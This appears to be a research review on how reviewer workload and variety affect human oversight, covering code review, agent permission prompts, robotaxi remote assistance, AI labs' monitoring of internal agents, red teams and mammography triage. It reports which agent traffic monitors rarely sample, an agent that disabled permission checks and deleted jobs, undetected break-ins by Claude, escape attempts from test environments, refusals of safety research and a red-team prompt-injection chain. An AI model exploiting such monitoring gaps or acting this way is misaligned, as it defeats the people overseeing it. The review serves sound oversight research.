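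Finding faults takes attention, which was scarce. In an invented example, serious faults get through in 2% of changes and developers later notice and reverse a quarter of them, so the reversal rate is 0.5%. If faults then get through in 3% of changes, but people examine so little code that they notice and reverse only a sixth, the rate is still 0.5%. The reversal rate can therefore stay the same while more faults get through, and restatements in auditing have the same weakness.

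Growth in the number of changes also lowers the measured reversal rate. If developers reverse 1% of each month's changes a month later, and the number of changes grows by 8% a month, reversals will make up only 0.93% of the current month's changes. The company's output grew by about 8% a month.

He and colleagues counted reversals without tracing which changes developers had reversed. The count would be more informative if it showed whether developers reversed a smaller share of the changes that a person had commented on than of those approved without comment. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and say that their measures could miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

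### People who run fleets of agents

Neither of these studies shows what happens as one person uses more agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) comes closer. It analyzes 2,135 public repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. Throughout the period studied, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people accounted for it.

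Among "fleet operators", people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already unusually low, at about 50%, in early 2024, before such agents were in use. The drop of about 20 points since then is therefore a fairer estimate of the effect of running many agents than the gap between 30% and the usual 80%. This drop may also have other causes, such as a move to projects that don't require review. The review rate measures only whether a second person reviewed the work, not how well.

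### Permission requests

People review an agent's code after it is written, but they answer permission requests before the agent acts. A single session can produce hundreds of these requests. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading them and just approve them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of coding agents that misused, or could misuse, their access to files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, so the agent no longer asked for permission. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. Six reports involved both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

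These problems need different remedies. Someone who turns on automatic approval has stopped reviewing, and might start again if they received fewer requests. More time wouldn't help someone who sees only the name of a script. Their sensitivity is low because the tool doesn't show them the evidence they need to tell a safe request from a dangerous one.

The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is. Only 158 of the 290 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. People also have little reason to file a report when they spot a dangerous request and refuse it. If most sessions ran with automatic approval, automatic approval would appear in many reports even if it added no risk. Zhong and colleagues do not give how many agents each person was running, so the reports can't be used to measure the effect of adding more directly.

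### Where developers direct their attention

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

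About 77% of them were more careful with requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% were more careful with unexpected requests. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the result instead.

Concentrating on risky requests makes sense when time is short, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, but only if people can tell which ones are risky. Someone who looks for the word "delete" would give little attention to a risky setup script that looks harmless.

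These are self-reports, and respondents may have described their own behavior too favorably. Salerno and colleagues describe eye-tracking research that found a gap between how people said they reviewed AI-written code and what they did. Almost half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, yet few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a plainly dangerous command, though this comparison is rough because the groups and situations differ. Salerno and colleagues also recruited volunteers partly through social media, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to respond.

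The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched agents work, perhaps because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. Some read every line of code meant for an established product but let the agent run freely on a prototype. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, as long as nobody later turns the prototype into a product without reviewing its code.

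Several of these developers also trusted agents more when they knew less about the subject. One said they usually had to trust the model when it used a software library they had never worked with. Another had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were not a good judge of the language.

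This can be consistent with the survey, in which people said they were more careful with unexpected requests, because someone can look longer at unfamiliar work and still be worse at judging it. Diversity could therefore increase both the time spent per item and the number of misses. Neither group of researchers tested this by comparing people with narrow and wide coverage.

Running several agents can also make their work harder to see. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed said it was impossible to know what an agent's sub-agents (helpers it starts for parts of a task) were doing or what instructions they had. A developer in this position may think they are supervising one agent when they are responsible for several.

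### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Driverless-car companies have published a few figures on how many cars their staff support. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, far more than the five to seven that people monitored best in the Coventry experiment.

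The two figures come from different jobs. People in the Coventry experiment watched every vehicle and had to notice when one needed help. Waymo's assistants do not monitor the cars continuously. A car's software sends them a request in an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked lane, and an assistant replies with advice that the software can reject. Cars that send no request take up none of an assistant's time, so the ratio of 43 does not measure how many cars one person could check for problems that the software misses.

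Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies, that each question goes to any free assistant with the right certification. The assistant typically deals with it in seconds and returns to a shared pool, so no assistant has 43 particular cars to look after. The collection of companies' replies opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

Waits are much shorter when assistants share the work. Suppose 70 assistants are each busy 80% of the time and take an average of 20 seconds per question. If each covers a separate group of cars, the queue formula used earlier gives an average wait of 80 seconds. If any of them can answer any question, the average wait falls to about a tenth of a second, because someone is nearly always free. The workload is invented, and certification requirements would make real waits longer. Sharing works well when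 the cars are alike and questions can be understood without much background. With AI agents doing long and varied tasks, whoever was free might need several minutes to understand the case, which would remove some of the advantage.

The staffing ratio doesn't measure how busy the assistants are. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, or 34 for every hour an assistant was on duty. If each ride produced one 20-second question, an assistant would be busy for 11 minutes of every hour. With five such questions per ride, the assistant would be busy for 57 minutes.

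*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) declined to disclose how often their assistants step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers. If so, the number of questions would overstate how often cars rely on human advice, and a useful disclosure would include both the number of questions sent and the number of answers used.

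The letters show that the companies organize the work differently. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, has 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's shifts last under eight hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are and can make fewer cars available to riders when the assistants have too much to do. None of the letters gives assistants' error rates, so they don't show whether shorter shifts or lighter loads lead to better advice.

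Motional's reply shows how the mix of questions can change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but that share has since fallen to about 6%. With interactions sorted by type, D was at most 0.19 in 2022. It could now be much higher if the other 94% are spread over many kinds of problem, or as low as 0.11 if they are all of one kind. As with content moderation, automating the most common cases may leave people with fewer but more varied decisions.

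The companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would disregard dangerous advice, but this safeguard apparently failed in one case. According to his office's account of a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

The car had asked for help, so the assistant didn't have to notice the problem unprompted. The assistant gave a wrong answer, and the car acted on it. Waymo assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time, and a quick wrong answer would score well on handling time. Markey's office asks whether a delayed video feed or unfamiliarity with US traffic law contributed, but doesn't say how many questions the assistant had been handling, so the case can't show whether a heavy workload caused the mistake.

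## Staffing of red teams and review staff at AI laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published some details of how their staff review AI systems. These case reports, mostly written by the companies, describe procedures and volumes. None compares reviewers by the number or variety of systems they cover.

### From alert to reader

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes how the company checked its employees' coding agents. For more than 90% of employees, a Claude model examined at least 10% of the agents' code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Another Claude model removed common false alarms and summarized the rest. An AI control researcher (someone who works on containing AI systems that may act against their developers' wishes) then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

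In Pistillo and colleagues' later figures, people read about 50 transcripts a week, or one for every 2,000 alerts, down from one for every 500 in February. Anthropic changed its monitors between the two periods, so an alert may not mean the same thing in both.

Reading so few transcripts is harmless if the software discards only false alarms. Anthropic tested the model that raises the alerts, which caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks and did better on three smaller sets. It did not test the filter that comes next. Suppose the filter wrongly discards 30% of real attacks, and the person recognizes 80% of those that remain. The whole process would then catch 0.91 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 51%. A perfect reader would raise this only to 64%, so giving the reader less to cover could not fix most of the problem. (The figures for the filter and the reader are invented.)

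The readers' workload is hard to judge because neither figure comes with the number of people who share the work. Even if one person read all 50 transcripts in 30 usable hours, they would have 36 minutes for each transcript, far more than the 19 seconds that content moderators in India had. The rarity of serious cases may be a bigger problem than the volume of transcripts. Neither Anthropic's monitors nor its employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage the company worries about. A reader might therefore go for months without seeing a serious case, and people in search experiments often miss targets that rarely appear.

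Anthropic says its employees' review of agents' commands seems weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It says this is probably because users become less cautious when nearly all reviews find nothing malicious, though it has not measured how their caution changes over time. Most users also let agents make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

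SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none triggered the highest level. Members of a safety oversight team and a security incident team reviewed the moderate cases, about 46 a week. Many came from deliberate red-teaming, so the reviewers saw more bad behavior than they would have in ordinary work.

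OpenAI also says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but it covers only behavior obvious enough for an employee to notice. Anything an agent hid from both the employee and the monitor would not be counted as a miss.

Decisions about customers' accounts create far more work. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. If a person spent five minutes on each appeal, the appeals would take about 33,000 hours, or 44 people working six hours a day for six months. Software may handle some of the appeals, so the human workload could be much smaller.

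### Work that never reaches a reviewer

A safety team may be formally responsible for all of a company's agents, but its members can review only what the monitors show them. Anthropic's monitors check some kinds of internal activity much more often than others. The first two columns below come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's next risk report. The last column shows how many times a behavior would have to occur for there to be an even chance that the monitor examined it at least once, assuming the monitor picks transcripts at random.

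| Internal activity | Share checked | Occurrences needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning output from common agent setups | 100% | 1 |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 3 |
| Reasoning output with signs of tool use | 5% | 14 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 350 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | about 3,500 |

According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. More reviewers would have made little difference, because the monitor was unlikely to examine those transcripts.

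Some agents had no monitoring. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

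In the contractor chats that ran without biological filters, The Next Web reports, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of flags. For eleven months, no reviewer saw anything the filters would have flagged.

A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar points out that one of Claude's break-ins to outside computers, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing its transcripts, which it began doing on July 23 after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure two days earlier. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this undermines Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehavior.

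Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That person no longer has to spot the attempt in time to stop it, but still has to work out what happened.

### Choosing which risks and models to cover

Companies can also reduce the variety of their reviewers' work by covering fewer risks. Anthropic's risk reports concentrate on four threats: misaligned behavior such as sabotage, automated AI research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. The company thinks that focusing on a few risks leads to better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin". The people who made this judgment do the work themselves, but they have not tested it.

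A team organized around the four threats might have nobody whose main job is to look for others. Offensive hacking is not one of the four, but according to ai.rud.is, it was the largest cause of changes in the August report.

Anthropic also studies some models much more closely than others. Its February report lists 19 Claude models by name, along with fine-tuned versions, internal models and small models for narrow jobs such as detecting misuse. The company had not evaluated the alignment of the fine-tuned versions or the small models, and it did not monitor how customers used Claude Gov, its version for national security work. It argues that many of its models pose little risk because they are less capable or seldom used. If that is right, the number of models greatly overstates how much its safety staff have to cover. But an unexamined model can still cause trouble, and the small models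 that filter misuse are important despite their size because reviewers depend on them.

Time limits have affected the testing of models too. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, finished three days late. The policy required new tests every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, so rushing it can make a dangerous model look safe.

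Anthropic's statement is an unusually direct admission that haste makes evaluation worse. It concerns the volume of testing, since the same tests are run half as often. The admission is also convenient for the company, which can do less testing. Anthropic published no comparison of rushed and unhurried tests, and a longer interval leaves new abilities unexamined for longer.

### Red teams at Microsoft and OpenAI

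Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team ran over 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. That is about one operation every two and a half weeks, though some probably overlapped.

They do not give the team's size or the hours spent on each product. On this record, every five full-time members could provide at most about ten person-weeks of work per product. The real figure would be lower because the team also builds tools and develops new tests.

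Microsoft released many more AI products, and the products became more varied as models began to handle images and sound and to act through other software. Bullwinkel and colleagues say these two changes together made fully manual testing impractical. Microsoft's red team built a tool called PyRIT, which generates attacks, runs them in bulk and scores the answers. It can also repeat an attack many times to estimate how often the attack works, which is tedious for a person.

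Their account also shows why counting models is a poor way to measure diversity. The same language model might help someone write stories in one product and summarize patients' records in another. A red teamer has to know what could go wrong in each setting, so testing the two products may have little in common. But knowing a model's limits can save work. For example, some models can't read instructions encoded in base64, so testers can skip attacks that use it.

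*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI assembles a group of outside red teamers for a particular model. Staff first decide which areas matter most, then recruit people who know them. For GPT-4, these areas included natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behavior. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading images and bias mattered more.

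Ahmad and colleagues list at least a dozen possible areas for testing, including medicine, law, privacy and elections. A group can cover a wide range of these even if each expert tests only their own field. The paper does not report how many people took part in each campaign or how long they worked, so it is unclear how many experts cover each area. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing takes a lot of time and money.

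OpenAI also reuses what the experts find. Red teamers testing DALL-E 3 discovered gaps in its defenses against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. The company used GPT-4 to write many more prompts based on theirs, and turned these into automatic tests. One expert's work can help to check later models without taking more of the expert's time. But these tests cover problems that someone has already found, so they can't replace a person searching for new ones.

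Neither company's account shows how many faults its red team missed. A team that finds nothing may have had a safe product or may have tested badly. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed recent cases and found that it was unclear what "red-teaming" covered. It warns that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A large number of red-teamed products is therefore weak evidence of thorough testing.

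### Specialists and generalists

Both companies say some answers need an expert to judge them. Microsoft found that language models could recognize simple problems such as hate speech or sexual content, but were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In several operations, its red teamers could not assess the risk themselves and had to ask specialists. The team has also worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress.

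Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models get better at difficult subjects, people will need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous. A reviewer whose knowledge stayed the same would then lose sensitivity, even if the number of systems or items did not increase. Covering many subjects would make it harder to keep up in each.

But specialists can miss problems outside their field. Microsoft's red team once found that a video-processing AI product used an outdated version of an ordinary software component, which could have let an attacker reach the company's internal resources with a malicious video file. Someone who knew only about language models might not have checked the component.

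In another attack, the red team used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of a product's internal functions, then hid instructions that made the product write a program calling those functions. Running the program exposed private user data. Each step might have looked minor to someone responsible for only that part. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these few cases to illustrate their lessons, so the cases can't show how often breadth helps.

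None of these accounts compares what specialists and generalists find in the same system. The results on auditors suggest giving each person a few related subjects, much as moderators' specialist queues do. A laboratory could test this by giving specialists and generalists the same model and number of hours, and having a separate panel confirm their findings. It would need to count findings in every area, because a test limited to biology would favor biologists.

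### Outside evaluators

In one example of narrow coverage, a staff member at METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. That is much more attention than most reviewers can give to part of one system. The staff member found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. But nobody spent the same three weeks on several systems for comparison, so the staff member may have found them because of skill or a fresh point of view rather than narrow coverage.

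METR as a whole covers much more. In under four months between March and June 2026, it published at least four assessments, involving two companies and quite different kinds of work. These include a review of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), the results of the monitoring exercise, a review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, and an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. As with audit offices, an organization's output does not show how varied each person's work was.

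An outside reviewer can also judge only the evidence a company provides. For the sabotage review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists further unpublished material, including Anthropic's internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring. METR also depends on companies for access to models. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it this access and free use of the models for its research.

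Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, welcomes the reports but cautions that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

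The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found at least one behavior that Anthropic missed. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to take part in AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic learned of this before release and says that such refusals are rare and easy to work around. The discovery shows the value of a second group that looks in different places, though one discovery doesn't prove that the institute's reviewers are better.

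The institute's work also illustrates how dividing a fixed number of test runs among more models makes a reviewer less likely to see each model's faults, even if the reviewer is alert and recognizes every fault that appears. In July 2026 it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, or 8.2%, a model took action against real targets on the internet. Suppose four models each misbehave at that rate, and an evaluator has time for 20 runs. Using all 20 on one model gives an 82% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. Dividing them equally among the four lowers the chance to 35% for each model.

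### What the law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or border control, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

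Article 26 also requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee or sets a minimum time per decision, though a regulator could argue that a person who has only a few seconds per case lacks the necessary support.

The Act's closest thing to a staffing rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The rule does not limit how many matches one person may review. A laboratory's internal coding agents will usually fall outside the high-risk categories, so these duties would not cover most of the people who read their transcripts.

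## Trials of ways to divide or lighten the load

The EU's rule that two people must confirm an identification resembles a long-standing practice in European breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The second reading doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. A large Swedish trial tested whether software could select the mammograms that need a second reader.

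### Sorting mammograms by risk

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the images without them.

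Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were slightly less common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but that difference could be due to chance.

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the other group (61,248 against 109,692), according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The interim results, after 80,000 women, showed the same reduction. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång, Josefsson and colleagues estimate in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, at 50 examinations an hour, the interim reduction would free one radiologist for 4.6 months.

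This is strong evidence that a screening program can drop most second readings without missing more cancers, at least with this software and these mostly experienced radiologists. It doesn't show that people read better when they have less to read. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, each rolling a die before a session to choose the group, and the trial cut the total number of readings but not necessarily the number in a session. The extra detections more likely came from the software's scores and marks.

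The researchers had hoped that the scores would shift the radiologists' criterion. Someone who knows that an image is high-risk should need less evidence to call the woman back, and someone reading low-risk images should need more. This uses the prevalence effect deliberately, by telling readers where cancers are common. The interim figures show how much the software concentrated them:

| Risk score | Women screened | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
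|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the women had 85% of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists still rejected many of the software's warnings. Even among the riskiest 1% or so of examinations, they called back only 39% of the women.

### Would the same sorting work for AI agents?

Before the trial, the researchers had a good idea of the software's errors. In earlier studies, the same version gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of those that emerged between screenings. The second figure matters more because it describes the cancers that radiologists tend to miss. Researchers can calculate it because a missed tumor usually grows until a doctor diagnoses it, and Sweden keeps a cancer registry.

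AI laboratories have no such registry. If an agent sabotages something and nobody notices, the case may never be recorded. A laboratory can test its monitor on synthetic attacks, as Anthropic did, but this is like testing the software on drawn tumors. Turan's finding that a reviewer should see only some actions has the same weakness, since it depends on how well the automatic check ranks them.

Another difference is that at least one radiologist read every mammogram. At AI companies, people read almost none of the transcripts that the monitor passes. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose there are 100 faulty transcripts, one reader catches 70% of the faults they see, and two readers together catch 80%. The table gives the number of faults caught:

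| Faulty transcripts that the monitor rates as high-risk | One reader for everything, two for high-risk transcripts | Two readers for high-risk transcripts, none for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 79 | 72 |
| 40 of 100 | 74 | 32 |

A poor monitor causes people to miss five faults when they read everything and 40 when they read only what it selects. The Swedish result therefore supports using a monitor to decide what gets a second reading much more than it supports using one to decide what people read at all.

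Tumors also don't change in response to screening software, but an agent that has learned what its monitor looks for could avoid it. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share the agent's blind spots. In either case, an error rate measured last year could be far too low today. Lång and colleagues worried about a milder form of this problem, because software companies keep updating their products. They planned to store the trial's mammograms to test later versions on them. A laboratory could likewise keep a store of transcripts with known faults, and add new kinds of fault as people discover them.

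The trial had two safeguards that a laboratory could copy. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Two radiologists read the images when the software failed to produce a score, which happened for 0.8% of women in the interim analysis. Anthropic, by contrast, did not monitor work that it did not log.

Results from ordinary screening agree with those of the trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's national program rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI assistance, while the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 5.7 per 1,000 without AI and 6.7 with it. Neither program assigned women at random, so other differences may account for part of the improvement.

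### How much a second reader adds

Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. If that applied to the Swedish women who had standard double reading, the second radiologist raised the share of cancers detected from about 67% to 74%, a modest gain for doubling the work. Two readers who each caught 67% and made their mistakes independently would together catch 89%.

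Readers' mistakes aren't independent, because some tumors are hard for everyone to see and others don't show on a mammogram at all. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the same problem in Wolfe's laboratory experiments, where if one person missed a target, the other usually did too. In the Swedish program, the second radiologist could also see the first one's verdict, which may have discouraged disagreement.

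A second reader should therefore add more if they differ from the first. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. One radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with a margin of error from no difference to 9% more. For AI transcripts, a second reviewer with different expertise would probably add more than one with the same training as the first, though none of these trials tested that.

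### Planting faults on purpose

Airports have seeded faults into real work for years. Their system, threat image projection, adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener afterwards that the threat was not real. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports do this to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback they would otherwise lack, and measure their performance. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

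The best evidence that the system helps screeners find more real weapons comes from experiments, since its use at many airports doesn't show that it does. In one experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and only 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers interrupted this work with ten bursts of 40 images. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and volunteers learned after each image whether they had been right.

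With these bursts, people were no more likely to miss a rare target than a common one. But they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same, so the bursts mainly changed their criterion, or how readily they reported a target. In two later experiments, one with airport screeners and one with specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer, bursts improved sensitivity too. The bursts are a problem for staffing because they added 400 images to 1,000 real ones, and their effect wears off within a few dozen images.

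Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether seeded targets help as much when scattered through the work as when concentrated in a burst. Students each did 250 ordinary searches for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of these searches contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra searches that always contained one. The scattered targets raised detection of the ordinary ones about as much as a concentrated burst did, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

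In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every seeded target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. The benefit for each letter grew with its share of the seeded targets. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared more often among the seeds, which may explain the benefit. They didn't inspect more of the display. Detection across both letters rose from 68% to 76%.

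If all the faults seeded among transcripts involve data theft, reviewers may become better at noticing data theft but no better at noticing sabotage. Becker and colleagues interpret the improvement as a gain in sensitivity, because false alarms hardly changed. However, false alarms this rare can hide a shift in criterion, as Thomson and colleagues argued about vigilance research.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared seeding with using a second reader. In one condition, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add seeded targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People who worked with seeds found more targets. When the images resembled real tumors, though, their false alarm rate almost tripled, to around 20%, and their sensitivity was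 no better. The researchers advised against a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a small advantage for either method.

Seeding is useful for measuring detection even if it doesn't improve it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining plenty of data before judging any screener, and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners need to find. If one bag in 50 has an inserted threat, a screener has to search 5,000 bags to see 100 inserted threats. Even with that many, a catch rate of 80% would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

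Reviewers of AI agents see far fewer items. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week could add five seeded ones, which would increase its work by 10%. After a year, it would know its overall catch rate to within about 5 percentage points. If its reviewers covered two systems each for half the year and six each for the other half, the team could reliably detect only a drop in the catch rate of about 15 points or more. Several teams would have to pool their results to detect a smaller drop.

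Planted transcripts also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some threats inserted into X-ray images look artificial, which could undermine the method. If reviewers can recognize planted transcripts by their style, they will catch most of them, and their manager will overestimate how many real faults they catch.

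### Breaks and rotation

In Mackworth's clock test, a half-hour break could reverse much of the decline in detection. At airports, the benefit of a break seems to depend on how busy the screener is. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for aviation security, describes a study of screeners on the job in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Transcript reviewers work much more slowly than baggage screeners, so they may be able to go longer without a break.

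Breaks also take up working time. If a reviewer with six hours for 120 transcripts followed May Mobility's schedule of ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work, and still had to finish, the time for each transcript would drop from 3 minutes to about 2 minutes 40 seconds. Hurrying might harm the reviews more than the rest improves them. A fair trial of breaks would reduce the number of transcripts along with the working time, or compare different break schedules with the same total rest time.

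Rotation changes what people work on instead of how long they work. Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino studied it in *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (2012), using two and a half years of records from staff processing home-loan applications at a Japanese bank. Workers were faster within a day when they specialized, but over many days those with more varied experience were faster. Part of the long-term benefit came from practice at changing tasks.

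A manager could combine the two by giving each reviewer one kind of transcript per day and changing the kind from day to day. But the bank study measured speed, and a reviewer can become faster by checking less. The bank also didn't assign tasks as part of a randomized experiment, so its more versatile workers may have been more capable to begin with. Whether rotation helps people catch more faults is still unknown.

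### Sharing systems or owning them

A team can give each person their own systems or make everyone responsible for all of them. Gao, Cummings and Solovey compared these arrangements in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, using a simulated search for disaster victims. Forty-eight people worked in pairs, and each pair had 24 robots. In half the pairs, each person controlled 12 robots and saw video only from those 12. In the other half, both people saw video from all 24 and could take over any robot their partner wasn't using. Every pair did three 25-minute sessions.

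The two kinds of pair found similar numbers of victims and made similar numbers of errors and misses. People who shared had twice as many robots to watch, while the total work for each pair stayed the same, so doubling the number of robots per person did no detectable harm. With only 24 pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also did not test the effect of diversity, because the robots were all of one type.

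People who shared reported a lower workload. The difference was clearest for the busier member of each pair, which suggests that partners helped each other. Pairs who shared also talked more, for about three minutes per session instead of one. Among these pairs, those who talked more made fewer errors, although this may be because good pairs talk more.

Gao and colleagues then used the experiment's data to simulate other conditions. Sharing helped most when one half of the robots produced much more work than the other, or when one partner was slow. When the work arrived evenly and one partner sometimes ignored waiting tasks, dividing the robots balanced the load better. For a review team, this means a shared queue helps with surges but makes it easier for someone to leave difficult cases to colleagues.

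The experiment also tested a time limit. In some sessions, an alert suggested moving on after 30 seconds with one robot, and in others the software forced a switch five seconds later. Pairs who divided the robots marked a victim's location an average of 103 seconds after the victim appeared on camera when there was no alert, 88 seconds with the suggestion and 129 seconds with the forced switch. Neither version increased the number of victims found. A reminder may help a reviewer who has spent too long on one transcript, but taking the transcript away could waste the work already done.

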